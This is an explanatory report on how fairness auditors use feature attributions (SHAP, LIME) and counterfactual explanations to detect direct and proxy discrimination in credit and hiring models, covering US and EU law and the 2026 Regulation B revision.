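# What explanation methods can and cannot show about discrimination by algorithms

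## Fairness audits and the explanations they use

Banks, employers and public bodies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. The model takes facts about a person, called inputs or features, and computes a prediction, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. A rule then turns the prediction into an approval or a refusal. A fairness audit checks the model, or the decisions made with it, for discrimination. The model's owner or an outsider can carry out the audit.

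Many current models are too complicated for anyone to tell by inspection how they reached a result, so auditors have come to rely on explanations. These are short statements, usually generated by a second piece of software, of what drove a prediction or what would have changed it. O'Shaughnessy (2023) observes in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* that engineers designed most of these methods for their own use, to find faults in their models. Whether the same methods can expose discrimination depends first on how discrimination is defined.

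### Direct use, proxies and group disparity

The law restricts decisions based on race, sex and age, which are called protected attributes. The plainest kind of discrimination is direct use of a protected attribute. For example, a model might take sex as an input and give a woman a lower score than a man with the same income, debts and job. Direct use is not always unlawful. US credit law lets lenders consider age in certain scoring systems, according to the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the credit discrimination rules.

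Leaving protected attributes out of a model prevents it from using them directly, but it can still use them indirectly through proxies, which are unprotected inputs that carry information about a protected attribute. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) gives postcodes as a proxy for race, personality tests for disability and keywords in a CV for gender. By this definition, nearly every entry in a credit file is a proxy to some degree. Income certainly is, since incomes differ between men and women and between racial groups. Disputes in real cases are therefore mostly about how the model uses the proxy.

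One way to test whether an input measures ability to pay or substitutes for race is to check whether it predicts repayment within each racial group. If income predicts repayment among both white and Black applicants, that is reasonable evidence that it measures ability to pay. If postcode predicts repayment across the whole population but not within either group, the model is using postcode as a substitute for race. Several inputs can together substitute for race even when none does so alone, which makes the substitution hard to spot in a list of inputs.

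A group disparity is a difference between groups in how often a model decides in their favour, whatever the cause. A lender could stop using postcode, judge everyone on income and debt, and still approve a smaller share of Black applicants because the groups differ in income. Conversely, a model that takes ten points off every woman's score will show equal approval rates if the women who apply earn enough more than the men to make up the ten points. An auditor therefore cannot tell from approval rates alone whether a model uses race or sex directly.

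US law divides these cases into disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, whether by using the attribute directly or by choosing a proxy in order to disadvantage a group. Disparate impact concerns a practice's effects and requires no intention to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer required a high-school diploma and passes in aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants far more often than white ones, and the company could not show that the requirements had much to do with performing the work. In a disparate-impact case, the complainant must first show that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others. The defendant may then justify the practice by a legitimate business need, but the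 practice still fails if an alternative would serve the same need with less harm to the group.

EU law divides discrimination differently, into direct and indirect, and neither depends on intention. Direct discrimination is treating a person less favourably, on a protected ground, than another person is or would be treated in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, whatever the employer's intention. Using a proxy that is inseparable from a protected attribute may therefore count as direct discrimination, which defendants have very little room to justify under EU law.

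| What the auditor finds | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| A protected attribute among the inputs | Disparate treatment, with exceptions such as age in some credit scoring | Direct discrimination, with few exceptions |
| A proxy that somebody chose to disadvantage a group | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| A proxy with no such purpose behind it | Disparate impact, if unjustified | Indirect discrimination, if unjustified; direct if inseparable from the attribute |
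| A group disparity and nothing more | The opening step of a disparate-impact case | The opening step of an indirect discrimination case |

The US column describes the general doctrine. For credit, its disparate-impact entries are now in dispute.

### Measuring a group disparity

Suppose that 1,000 men and 500 women apply for a loan, and the lender approves 600 of the men (60%) and 225 of the women (45%). The approval-rate difference is 15 percentage points. The approval-rate ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.75. When the rates are equal, which Fragkathoulas and colleagues call statistical parity, the difference is zero and the ratio is one. In their 1978 guidelines, US employment regulators adopted a rule of thumb that a ratio below four fifths is evidence of adverse impact. By that standard, the lender's ratio would be evidence of adverse impact on women.

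The two measures can give quite different impressions. If the same lender became far stricter and approved 4% of men and 3% of women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the difference would shrink to one percentage point. Both measures also compare approval rates, so they can hide a large relative gap in refusals. If the lender approved 98% of men and 96% of women, the ratio would be 0.98, which looks close to perfect, but the lender would refuse women twice as often as men.

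Some auditors object to equal approval rates as a target because the groups may differ in how many of their members would repay. A measure called equal opportunity instead compares, among people who would repay, the share that the model approves in each group. This is hard to measure in practice because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Auditors of credit models therefore use approval rates more often than they should in theory.

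### Who audits, and what they can see

The company that built or bought the model can see the training data, the model's inner workings and every prediction. Many lenders also hire specialists for the audit. But the company often lacks data on the protected attribute itself. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, limits the collection of protected information and requires lenders to gather certain data for monitoring (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Outside mortgage lending, a US lender that wants to measure a racial gap usually has to estimate race from surnames and addresses. Another weakness of internal audits, which O'Shaughnessy takes from earlier work on accountability, is that the developer supplies the information, judges it and decides what to do about it, so nobody outside can force a change.

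Regulators can demand records, and US mortgage lenders already have to file data on their applications, including race and outcome. Such data can show that outcomes differ by race. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) cites a report by New York's attorney general, which found that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size. These figures make an innocent explanation less plausible, but they do not identify the input or the person responsible. Regulators will get less data on small-business loans than they had once planned, because a CFPB rule of 1 May 2026 removed pricing and the reasons for denial from what lenders must report.

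Outside researchers, journalists and campaign groups usually have the least access. Some have black-box access, which means they can send the model invented applicants and record its predictions. Fragkathoulas and colleagues distinguish this from complete access to the model's internals and from an intermediate level, access to gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes as each input changes.

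An auditor can learn something about a lender even without a model to query. In a November 2024 study, the CFPB and the Department of Justice sent Black and white testers, posing as well-qualified small business owners, on 100 visits to 23 lenders. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), staff encouraged the Black testers less to apply and steered them more often towards products they had not requested. This kind of testing can detect unequal treatment by staff, but it does not show how a scoring model works.

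Outsiders with the least access have only explanations. A lawyer with clients' refusal letters, for example, sees only what the company chose to write and also has the problem of verifying it.

### Three kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to a prediction. For one refused applicant, the scores might be minus 20 for a short time in the present job, minus 10 for recent credit inquiries and plus 2 for income. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods. SHAP divides the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the original model for cases close to the applicant's, and takes the scores from that simple model. Both explain a single decision, though auditors often average the scores over many people to describe the model as a whole.

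A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. For example, a lender would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $32,000 instead of $29,000. To find such a change, the software searches for an imaginary applicant who resembles the real one as closely as possible but gets the opposite result. The search can include traits that people can't alter, so the explanation might be that the applicant would have succeeded if ten years older, or if male. This makes the method attractive to people looking for discrimination. Many different changes would usually reverse the same refusal, so the explanation given is one chosen from many possible ones.

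A recourse explanation is a counterfactual explanation limited to changes the person could make. It leaves out immutable features, which are inputs the person cannot change, such as age or place of birth. The result reads as advice, such as "pay off $2,000 of card debt and apply again." Some applicants have a fixed prediction, meaning that no change open to them would reverse the refusal. Leaving out immutable features makes the explanation more useful to an applicant, but it also hides several of the inputs an auditor would most want to see.

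### The adverse action notice

US lenders had to explain refusals long before this software existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress extended it to race, colour, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons, either at once or on request, in a document called an adverse action notice.

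O'Shaughnessy explains that Regulation B requires a lender to state the principal reasons for a refusal and to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but it need not describe how the factor affected the result. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons. The CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and four has become the customary limit, partly because a separate law on credit reports caps its own list of factors at four.

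The official commentary also outlines ways to choose the reasons. One way is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose a points system gives an applicant 10 points for length of employment where the average is 30, 15 for recent credit inquiries where the average is 25, and 40 for income where the average is 38. The applicant is 20 points below average on length of employment, 10 below on recent inquiries, and slightly above on income, so the notice would list length of employment and recent inquiries. Those are the same scores as in the feature attribution above, so the principal reasons chosen this way are a feature attribution without the numbers.

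The notice has three aims. The first is to expose discrimination or, better still, deter it. According to a 1976 Senate report, lenders would hold back from discriminating "if creditors know they must explain their decisions". The second is to let people correct errors. An applicant who reads of a bankruptcy that never happened, for example, can dispute the record. The third is to help people improve their credit before they apply again. It is uncertain how well the notice achieves these aims. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer of one lender who thinks the requirement makes those who choose a model's inputs face a useful question: "Are you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" Other analysts find the notices hard to act on and of little practical value to consumers.

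The officer's question would embarrass a lender that used sex as an input, but it would be much less embarrassing for one that used a proxy such as length of employment, which looks respectable in a letter. A woman who went back to work last year after raising children cannot tell from her own letter whether this factor disadvantages women more than men, or whether it predicts repayment well enough to justify its weight. Even to begin to find out, one would need many letters and the sex of each recipient.

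Complex models also make the accuracy requirement harder to meet. In May 2022 the CFPB stated that a lender cannot use as an excuse that its technology is too complicated to understand, and warned that explanations from approximate models might not be accurate enough. That warning applies directly to LIME. The CFPB later added that a lender using AI may not just choose the closest reason on the sample form if it was not the real reason. O'Shaughnessy shows that the agency's attitude to algorithms changes with the administration, so such guidance is less dependable than the regulation's own requirement for accurate reasons.

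### Disparate impact in US credit law since 2025

The CFPB's latest revision of Regulation B kept the duty to give reasons but dropped disparate impact. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit, modeled on *Griggs*. In April 2025 an executive order turned federal policy against disparate-impact liability, according to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026). The CFPB stopped using the doctrine in its supervision of lenders before it changed the regulation, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The CFPB (2025) published its proposal on 13 November. The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), and the agency adopted the rule as proposed on 22 April 2026.

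The revised regulation states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. A neutral criterion now breaches the regulation only if it serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has taken intention to mean acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts read the new rule the same way, a lender could know that an input harms Black applicants and keep it for profit without breaching the regulation.

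The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of the statute. It also argues that fear of liability may deter lenders from policies that would widen access to credit, and that the doctrine pushes them towards balancing approvals by race, which raises constitutional problems. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which is suing to overturn the rule, replies that "on the basis of" is the effects language the Court applied in *Griggs*. It adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination, and that the agency has produced no example of racial balancing in fifty years. The history supports the Alliance, but the text supports it less, because the employment statute in *Griggs* also covered practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the credit statute has no such phrase. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), another legal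 blog, the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB if the case gets that far.

The revised regulation took effect on 21 July 2026 and was still in force in early December. The Alliance and its fellow plaintiffs did not ask the court in Washington to suspend it while the case proceeds, and written argument there runs until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Other federal bodies have moved the same way as the CFPB. Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

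The CFPB's rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or state law, so the disparate-impact doctrine survives there. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. New Jersey has also issued a disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it drives lenders towards race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

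Two of the plaintiffs in the Washington case, BLDS and SolasAI, are consultancies that test lenders' models for discrimination. Both say they have already lost work as lenders reorganise in response to the change. Trade groups for banks and business told the CFPB they worry that a lender which looks for disparities and corrects them might now be accused of disparate treatment for doing so.

The change also alters what an audit has to prove. Under the effects test, a finding that postcode lowers approval rates for Black applicants, with no adequate business reason, could support a claim regardless of the lender's intent. Under the revised Regulation B, the same finding must be paired with evidence of purpose, and attribution scores and counterfactuals don't show why someone put postcode into the model. A state attorney general or a European court could still act on the effect alone. An explanation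 may therefore be strong evidence in one jurisdiction and close to worthless in another, so an auditor has to ask which kind of discrimination it could reveal before relying on it.

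## What a feature's score says about reliance on a protected attribute

When companies refuse a loan application, they typically score its inputs with SHAP or LIME and list the top-scoring ones in the letter, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024). An auditor could also look up a model's score for race or sex. A large score can show that the model relies on the attribute, and a score of zero can show that it doesn't, but whether they do depends on how the software calculates the score, especially how it handles the inputs it has to treat as unknown.

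### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a way to explain any model's predictions without examining its inner workings. To explain one refusal, the software makes several thousand copies of the application with altered details, such as a higher income or a shorter job history, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a linear formula to these predictions, giving more weight to copies that more closely resemble the real application. The formula's coefficients are the scores.

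In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). The original model is f, π measures how close each copy is to the real application, and L is the squared difference between the two models' predictions, weighted by π. Ω penalises complexity. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, it rules out formulas with more than a chosen number of inputs.

LIME can expose a model that relies on the wrong thing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. An auditor looking for a proxy for a protected attribute hopes to find this kind of reliance.

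However, a linear formula may fit badly even close to the applicant. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran LIME on a model that predicts people's incomes. In the median case, the formula accounted for about 55% of the variation in the model's predictions around the person, and in a fifth of cases it accounted for less than half. The limit on the number of inputs is also a problem for audits, because the formula can leave out an input with a small but real effect. If race has the fifth-largest effect and the formula includes only four inputs, race will not appear in the explanation.

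LIME also alters each input independently of the others, so some of the applicants it generates will be 22 years old with 30 years in the same job. As a result, if a model ignores sex, LIME will give sex a coefficient of about zero, even if the model relies heavily on an input that is nearly a copy of sex.

### SHAP: sharing out the difference from the average

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses an idea from game theory, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 proposal for dividing a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for the applicant and the average prediction.

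Imagine that the software starts with no information about the applicant, so its best estimate is the average prediction. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and notes how much the estimate moves at each step. The size of each step depends on the order, since an applicant's income adds less once the job title is known. The software therefore averages over every possible order, and the average step for an input is its score. For a model with n inputs, the formula for input i is:

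φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in the expected prediction when i is also known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 30 inputs there are about a billion sets, so most software uses a sample of them.

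The scores add up to the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy and others call completeness. If the only scores are minus 20 for job history, minus 10 for recent credit inquiries and plus 2 for income, the applicant's prediction is 28 points below the average. LIME's scores need not add up this way. Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley's division is the only additive one that satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions: a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs.

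This property is attractive to an auditor because it leaves no part of the prediction unexplained, but it fixes only the total. How that total is divided between race and a proxy for race depends on v(S), and the formula does not determine how to calculate v(S). Most models can't run on an application with blanks, so the software has to fill in values for the unknown inputs.

### Two scores for the same model

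Suppose that a protected attribute A is 1 for half of all applicants and 0 for the rest, and that a proxy Z equals A with probability 0.9 in each group. The model approves everyone with Z = 1, refuses everyone else, and never uses A. It approves 90% of applicants with A = 1 and 10% of those with A = 0, a gap of 80 percentage points.

Take an approved applicant with A = 1 and Z = 1. The prediction is 1 and the average is 0.5, so the scores must add up to 0.5. We can fill in an unknown input by drawing it independently from all applicants, or we can use correlations and draw it only from applicants who share the known inputs. The expected predictions are as follows.

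| What the software knows | Unknown inputs drawn independently | Unknown inputs filled in from correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A = 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Z = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 1 and Z = 1 | 1 | 1 |

With independent draws, revealing A never changes the prediction, so A scores 0 and Z scores 0.5. With correlated draws, revealing A before Z raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, because 90% of people with A = 1 also have Z = 1. Revealing A after Z adds nothing. A's score is the average of 0.4 and 0, which is 0.2. Z adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its score is 0.3.

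An auditor could therefore report either that the model makes no use of the protected attribute or that the attribute accounts for two fifths of the applicant's advantage, even though the model and the gap of 0.8 between the groups are the same in both reports.

A model that outputs A itself is the plainest case of discrimination. With independent draws, it scores 0.5 for A and 0 for Z, the reverse of the earlier result. Its correlation-based scores are 0.3 for A and 0.2 for Z, close to the 0.2 and 0.3 of the model that never uses A. This small difference disappears as the proxy gets closer to the attribute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the case in which two inputs always match and the model uses only one of them. The correlation-based version splits the credit equally between the two, so the scores don't show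 which input the model uses.

### Direct use and proxies need different versions

Scores based on independent draws show how the prediction changes if somebody changes one input and leaves the rest alone, while correlation-based scores show how much an observer would learn about the prediction from knowing that input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, recommends the independent version (called "interventional" in the technical literature) for finding faults and mechanisms, and the correlation-based version ("conditional") for measuring how informative an input is in the existing data.

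The independent version is better for detecting direct use of a protected attribute. Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the right version in general, because an explanation should not credit an input that the model ignores. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. With this distinction, the only causal fact an auditor needs is that the program's inputs determine its output, so no theory of how sex affects careers is required.

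That argument is persuasive about the program, but discrimination law also covers what happens outside it. If a hiring model marks down pregnant applicants and pregnancy is a separate input, sex gets an independent score of zero, yet under *Dekker* the employer has committed direct sex discrimination. To detect a proxy, an auditor has to use the correlation between the proxy and the protected attribute, which the independent version deliberately removes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute among researchers over whether credit for an indirect influence is a paradox or the purpose of computing the scores.

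The correlation-based version has its own serious weakness as a test for proxies, because A's score would be 0.2 whether Z was a postcode with no bearing on repayment or an income that predicts repayment well in both groups. The score can direct an auditor to a model worth investigating, but the auditor still has to find out what the proxy measures. This version would also produce strange refusal letters, because a refused applicant with A = 1 but Z = 0 would be told that A counted 0.2 in their favour, although the model never used A.

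Each version also has a practical drawback. Correlation-based scores require a second model of how the inputs are related, and that model may be inaccurate for small groups. Independent draws create applicants who could not exist, and the predictions of the model being explained may be arbitrary for them because its training data included nothing similar.

Another option is to change an input and let everything it causes change too. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) develops this approach and separates an input's direct contribution from its indirect one. If A causes Z in the example, A again scores 0.2, all of it indirect. If a common cause produced both A and Z, changing A would not affect Z, and A would score 0. The data are identical in the two cases, so the auditor has to choose between them on other grounds.

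This is why Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that explanations computed after the fact cannot certify a fair decision process without causal assumptions. The conclusion seems right for proxies, but it is too strong for direct use of the protected attribute. An auditor who can query the model can test for direct use without any assumptions about society, by changing the protected attribute, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the prediction changes.

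It is often unclear which version of SHAP an audit used. Lundberg and Lee's definition accounts for correlations between features, but they suggested approximating it by assuming that features are independent, which makes the computation much easier. Popoola and Sheppard's survey still gives the correlation-based definition, while Patel describes independent draws as the software's default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore asks researchers to name the version they used, and auditors should name it in their reports too.

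### When the protected attribute is not an input

The example makes the auditor's job easier by including A among the inputs. Lenders generally leave race and sex out of their models, and an attribute that is not an input normally gets no score. If A were left out, the model that outputs Z would have a single score, 0.5 for Z, under either version, and nothing in the explanation would connect Z with A.

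An auditor who knows each applicant's group can avoid this problem by adding A to the list of inputs as a dummy that the model ignores. Correlation-based scores then give A 0.2, and Z's score falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The model has not changed, so a proxy's score depends partly on which other inputs are on the list. Scores based on independent draws would always give the dummy zero because the model ignores it, so that zero would not be evidence of fairness.

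The dummy also requires data on race, which many US lenders can only estimate. Errors in those estimates would weaken the measured correlation between race and the proxy, so the score for race would probably be too low.

### A tiny score for race beside a large disparity

An experiment in *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) shows the same pattern in real data. The paper introduces a tool that lets programmers check a dataset for discrimination before they train a model on it. The tool trains its own small neural network on the data and examines that network. The experiment used Adult, a standard research dataset of 32,561 records from 1994 US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The inputs included race, sex, age and country of origin.

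Race had a SHAP importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for years of education, 0.690 for age and 0.688 for marital status. But when Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari compared racial groups, one group's rate of favourable predictions was 0.564 times the other's. If lenders gave loans to the people predicted to have high incomes, one group would get loans little more than half as often as the other, far below the four-fifths threshold.

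The importance figure is an average over everybody, so it can hide what happens to a minority. Suppose 10% of applicants are Black and a model takes 10 points off each of them. SHAP compares everyone with the overall average, so each Black applicant gets a race score of minus 9 and everyone else gets plus 1. The average size of the race score is only 1.8. The average could also hide some effect of race in the Adult data, where most people are white, but it could not hide much. If the minority were 15% of the sample and the effect of race were the same for everyone, an average of 0.010 would imply a direct effect of about 0.04 on the tool's scale, which would shift a person's predicted chance by no more than one percentage point.

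Direct use of race therefore explains very little of the disparity. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari infer that race acts through correlated inputs and call this proxy discrimination. Race very likely does act through correlated inputs, but calling this proxy discrimination goes beyond the evidence, because incomes in 1994 differed between racial groups and even a perfect predictor of income would have produced a group disparity. To support the claim, one would have to check whether marital status, for instance, predicts income within each racial group. The disparity figure is also rough, because it comes from a sample of 500 people and the tool divides every attribute into two groups, a method its developers admit is unsuitable for attributes with several categories.

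The tool's most striking result, that 96% of the people sampled on Adult suffer individual discrimination, deserves less weight. For each person, the tool varies the protected attributes, averages the predictions and measures how uncertain the average is. A model that ignored the protected attributes would therefore get the worst possible result for anyone whose chance it put at 50%. The tool's results on a German credit dataset seem to reflect this. It flagged everyone, even though changing age and sex hardly moved the predictions. On average, a person's lowest prediction was 94% of their highest. On Adult the figure was 58%, which is much better evidence that the model uses protected attributes directly. But that figure covers all four attributes together, and given the SHAP scores, age is a more likely source than race.

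### Why a zero does not prove that the model ignores an attribute

Even with independent draws and the protected attribute among the inputs, a SHAP score of zero does not guarantee that the attribute can change freely without affecting a single person's prediction. People commonly read a zero score this way, and Cheon and colleagues list this as a property of attribution scores.

A hypothetical hiring model uses only sex and whether the applicant has children. Half of the applicants are women, and half of each sex have children. The model gives fathers 60 points, men without children 50, mothers 50 and women without children 80, so the average is 60. To explain a mother's 50 points, SHAP averages the changes in expected score over both orders of revealing her sex and that she has children. Revealing her sex first raises the expected score from 60 to 65, the average for women. Revealing it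 second lowers the expected score from 55, the average for parents, to 50. These changes average to 0, so sex scores 0 and having children scores minus 10. But a father with the same application would have received 10 points more. The explanation attributes the mother's below-average score entirely to having children, although the model gives men more points if they have children. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), the Supreme Court held that US employment law does not let an employer have one hiring policy for mothers of young children and another for fathers.

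The two inputs in this case are uncorrelated, so both versions of SHAP give the same misleading zero. An auditor who looked at other applicants would soon find nonzero scores for sex, so the zero is most likely to mislead an applicant or a lawyer who sees only one explanation.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For inputs with many possible values, such as age or income, scores of this type can be no better than random guessing as a guide to how a model behaves near a particular person. The theorem applies to any method that is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the prediction minus a baseline, and linear, meaning that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP with independent draws is both. The theorem also assumes a class of models, such as neural networks,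 that is flexible enough to behave one way near that person and quite differently elsewhere.

Suppose a model's only input is age, its average output is 60, and it gives a 40-year-old applicant 65. Completeness requires age to get a score of plus 5. But the model might give 65 to everyone over 35, in which case being slightly older would change nothing. Or its output might rise or fall steeply around age 40. Age gets the same score in all three cases because the score compares the applicant with the whole population. It therefore can't show whether the model penalises slightly older applicants.

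The theorem shows that the scores can be wrong for flexible models, not that they always are. It is not a concern for a lender with a simple points system, because the points can be read directly. It also does not cover attributes with only two values, the correlation-based version of SHAP, or methods such as LIME whose scores need not add up. But in experiments on trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attribution methods performed close to random guessing.

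Their remedy is to define a precise question and test the model on it directly. If the question is whether the model penalises age, the auditor can submit the same application with different ages and compare the predictions. For an attribute with two values, two queries per applicant are enough. The theorem does not apply to this method, because the auditor observes the model's behaviour instead of inferring it from a summary. Attribution scores are therefore largely redundant as a test of direct use, at least for anyone with black-box access. Queries are less useful for proxies, because they can show that the model responds to postcode but not whether postcode is standing in for race.

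### Baselines, encodings and retraining

SHAP scores measure a distance from an average, so they also depend on the group used to calculate that average. For a simple points system with independent draws, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to an input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose a model subtracts 10 points from every woman. If half of the comparison group are women, a woman's score for sex is minus 5. If the comparison group is all male, it is minus 10. If the company compares women only with other women, every woman's score for sex is zero, and the explanations don't show the penalty.

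No choice of comparison group is neutral. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender compare a refused applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. If most of the people who pass are men, the pass-mark comparison will make a penalty on women look larger. For an audit of sex discrimination, it makes most sense to compare women with otherwise similar men, and to publish that choice.

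How a company encodes an input also matters. Patel tested this by training a model on the Adult data, then rounding people's ages before giving them to the unchanged model. The crudest rounding used three age bands of equal width, so everyone under about 41 became 29. Patel then explained the predictions for the same 120 people with both methods, and compared the changes in age's score with the random variation between repeated runs on unrounded data.

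In all six versions of the rounding, SHAP's score for age changed by between 2.4 and 59 times this random variation. LIME's change exceeded the random variation in only two versions, partly because LIME varies so much from run to run. The rounding changed the predicted class of at most 5.8% of the people, but in each version between 45% and 94% of all the people had a large change in SHAP's age score with no change of class. The rounding barely changed the order of importance, and the top three inputs typically stayed the same. It would therefore not have changed a letter listing the main reasons, but it might have changed an auditor's judgement of how heavily the model relies on age.

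Patel notes that, for SHAP, rounding the ages is mathematically the same as explaining the unchanged model for people who really have the rounded ages, so the scores moved partly because the model received different ages. This weakens the result as a criticism of SHAP, but an auditor who sees only the scores has the same problem. Encoding can also split a score. If a company gives each racial category its own column, race will have several small scores, which may all rank below income. The auditor should add them up for each applicant before ranking the features.

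A feature's score can also change when the company retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that if a proxy and an innocent input are strongly correlated and about equally important, which ranks higher is a coin toss. Training the model again on the same data, with a different random starting point, can reverse the order. In their credit example, one version of the model leads to a letter that gives low income as the reason, and another to a letter that gives a high ratio of debt to income. How often this happens depends heavily on the data. When the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, 28% of the stated reasons changed between versions, but with correlations between 0.5 and 0.7, none did.

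When a model with strongly correlated inputs is retrained, its SHAP scores can change because the model itself has changed. If one version relies on postcode and the next on income, both sets of scores may be correct, and the applicants whom the first version refused were still refused because of postcode. Caraker and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they conclude that SHAP audits for proxies are unreliable whenever inputs are strongly correlated. The risk is in applying an audit of one version to later versions. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie between inputs that the average cannot separate. A regulator could use this to see what a lender's training procedure tends to produce. It would be a poor basis for an adverse action notice, because Regulation B requires the notice to give the factors that the lender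 actually scored, and only one of those models made the decision.

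## Tracing a gap between groups to its sources

A feature attribution explains one decision, but disparate-impact and indirect discrimination cases begin with a difference between groups. To explain that difference, auditors can average each feature's attribution scores within each group, subtract one group's average from the other's, and treat the result as that feature's share of the gap.

### Subtracting average scores

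The method works because SHAP scores add up for groups as they do for individuals: a group's average scores sum to the group's average prediction minus the overall average. Subtracting one group from the other cancels the overall average:

average prediction in group 1 − average prediction in group 0 = Σ (average φᵢ in group 1 − average φᵢ in group 0)

For example, suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to a lender, and that the men average 62 points and the women 54.

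| Input | Men's average score | Women's average score | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Income | +2.5 | −2.5 | 5 |
| Missed payments | −1.5 | +1.5 | −3 |
| Total | +4 | −4 | 8 |

Missed payments have a negative share because these women miss fewer payments than the men, which narrows the gap.

In the earlier example, the model approves everyone with Z = 1, and Z matches A for 90% of each group. With independent draws, A's score is zero for everybody. Z's score is 0.5 for people with Z = 1 and -0.5 for the rest, so it averages 0.4 in one group and -0.4 in the other, and the whole gap of 0.8 is attributed to Z. Correlated draws would split the gap evenly, with 0.4 for A and 0.4 for Z. Independent draws are more useful to an auditor who wants to know what the lender would have to change, because removing A from this model would change nothing.

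The software must use the same comparison group for everybody, or the gap will disappear from the explanation. The auditor also must decide which gap to explain. A difference in average points may produce a large difference in approvals or none, depending on where the lender sets the pass mark. To explain approval rates, the auditor should compute scores for the decision itself, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

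Group averages can also hide discrimination within a group. The earlier hiring model that gave mothers ten points fewer than fathers gives women an average of 65 points and men 55, because it favours childless women. The subtraction attributes all ten points of the gap to sex, in women's favour. An auditor who suspects this has to repeat the subtraction for parents alone.

### Whether the lender may use the input

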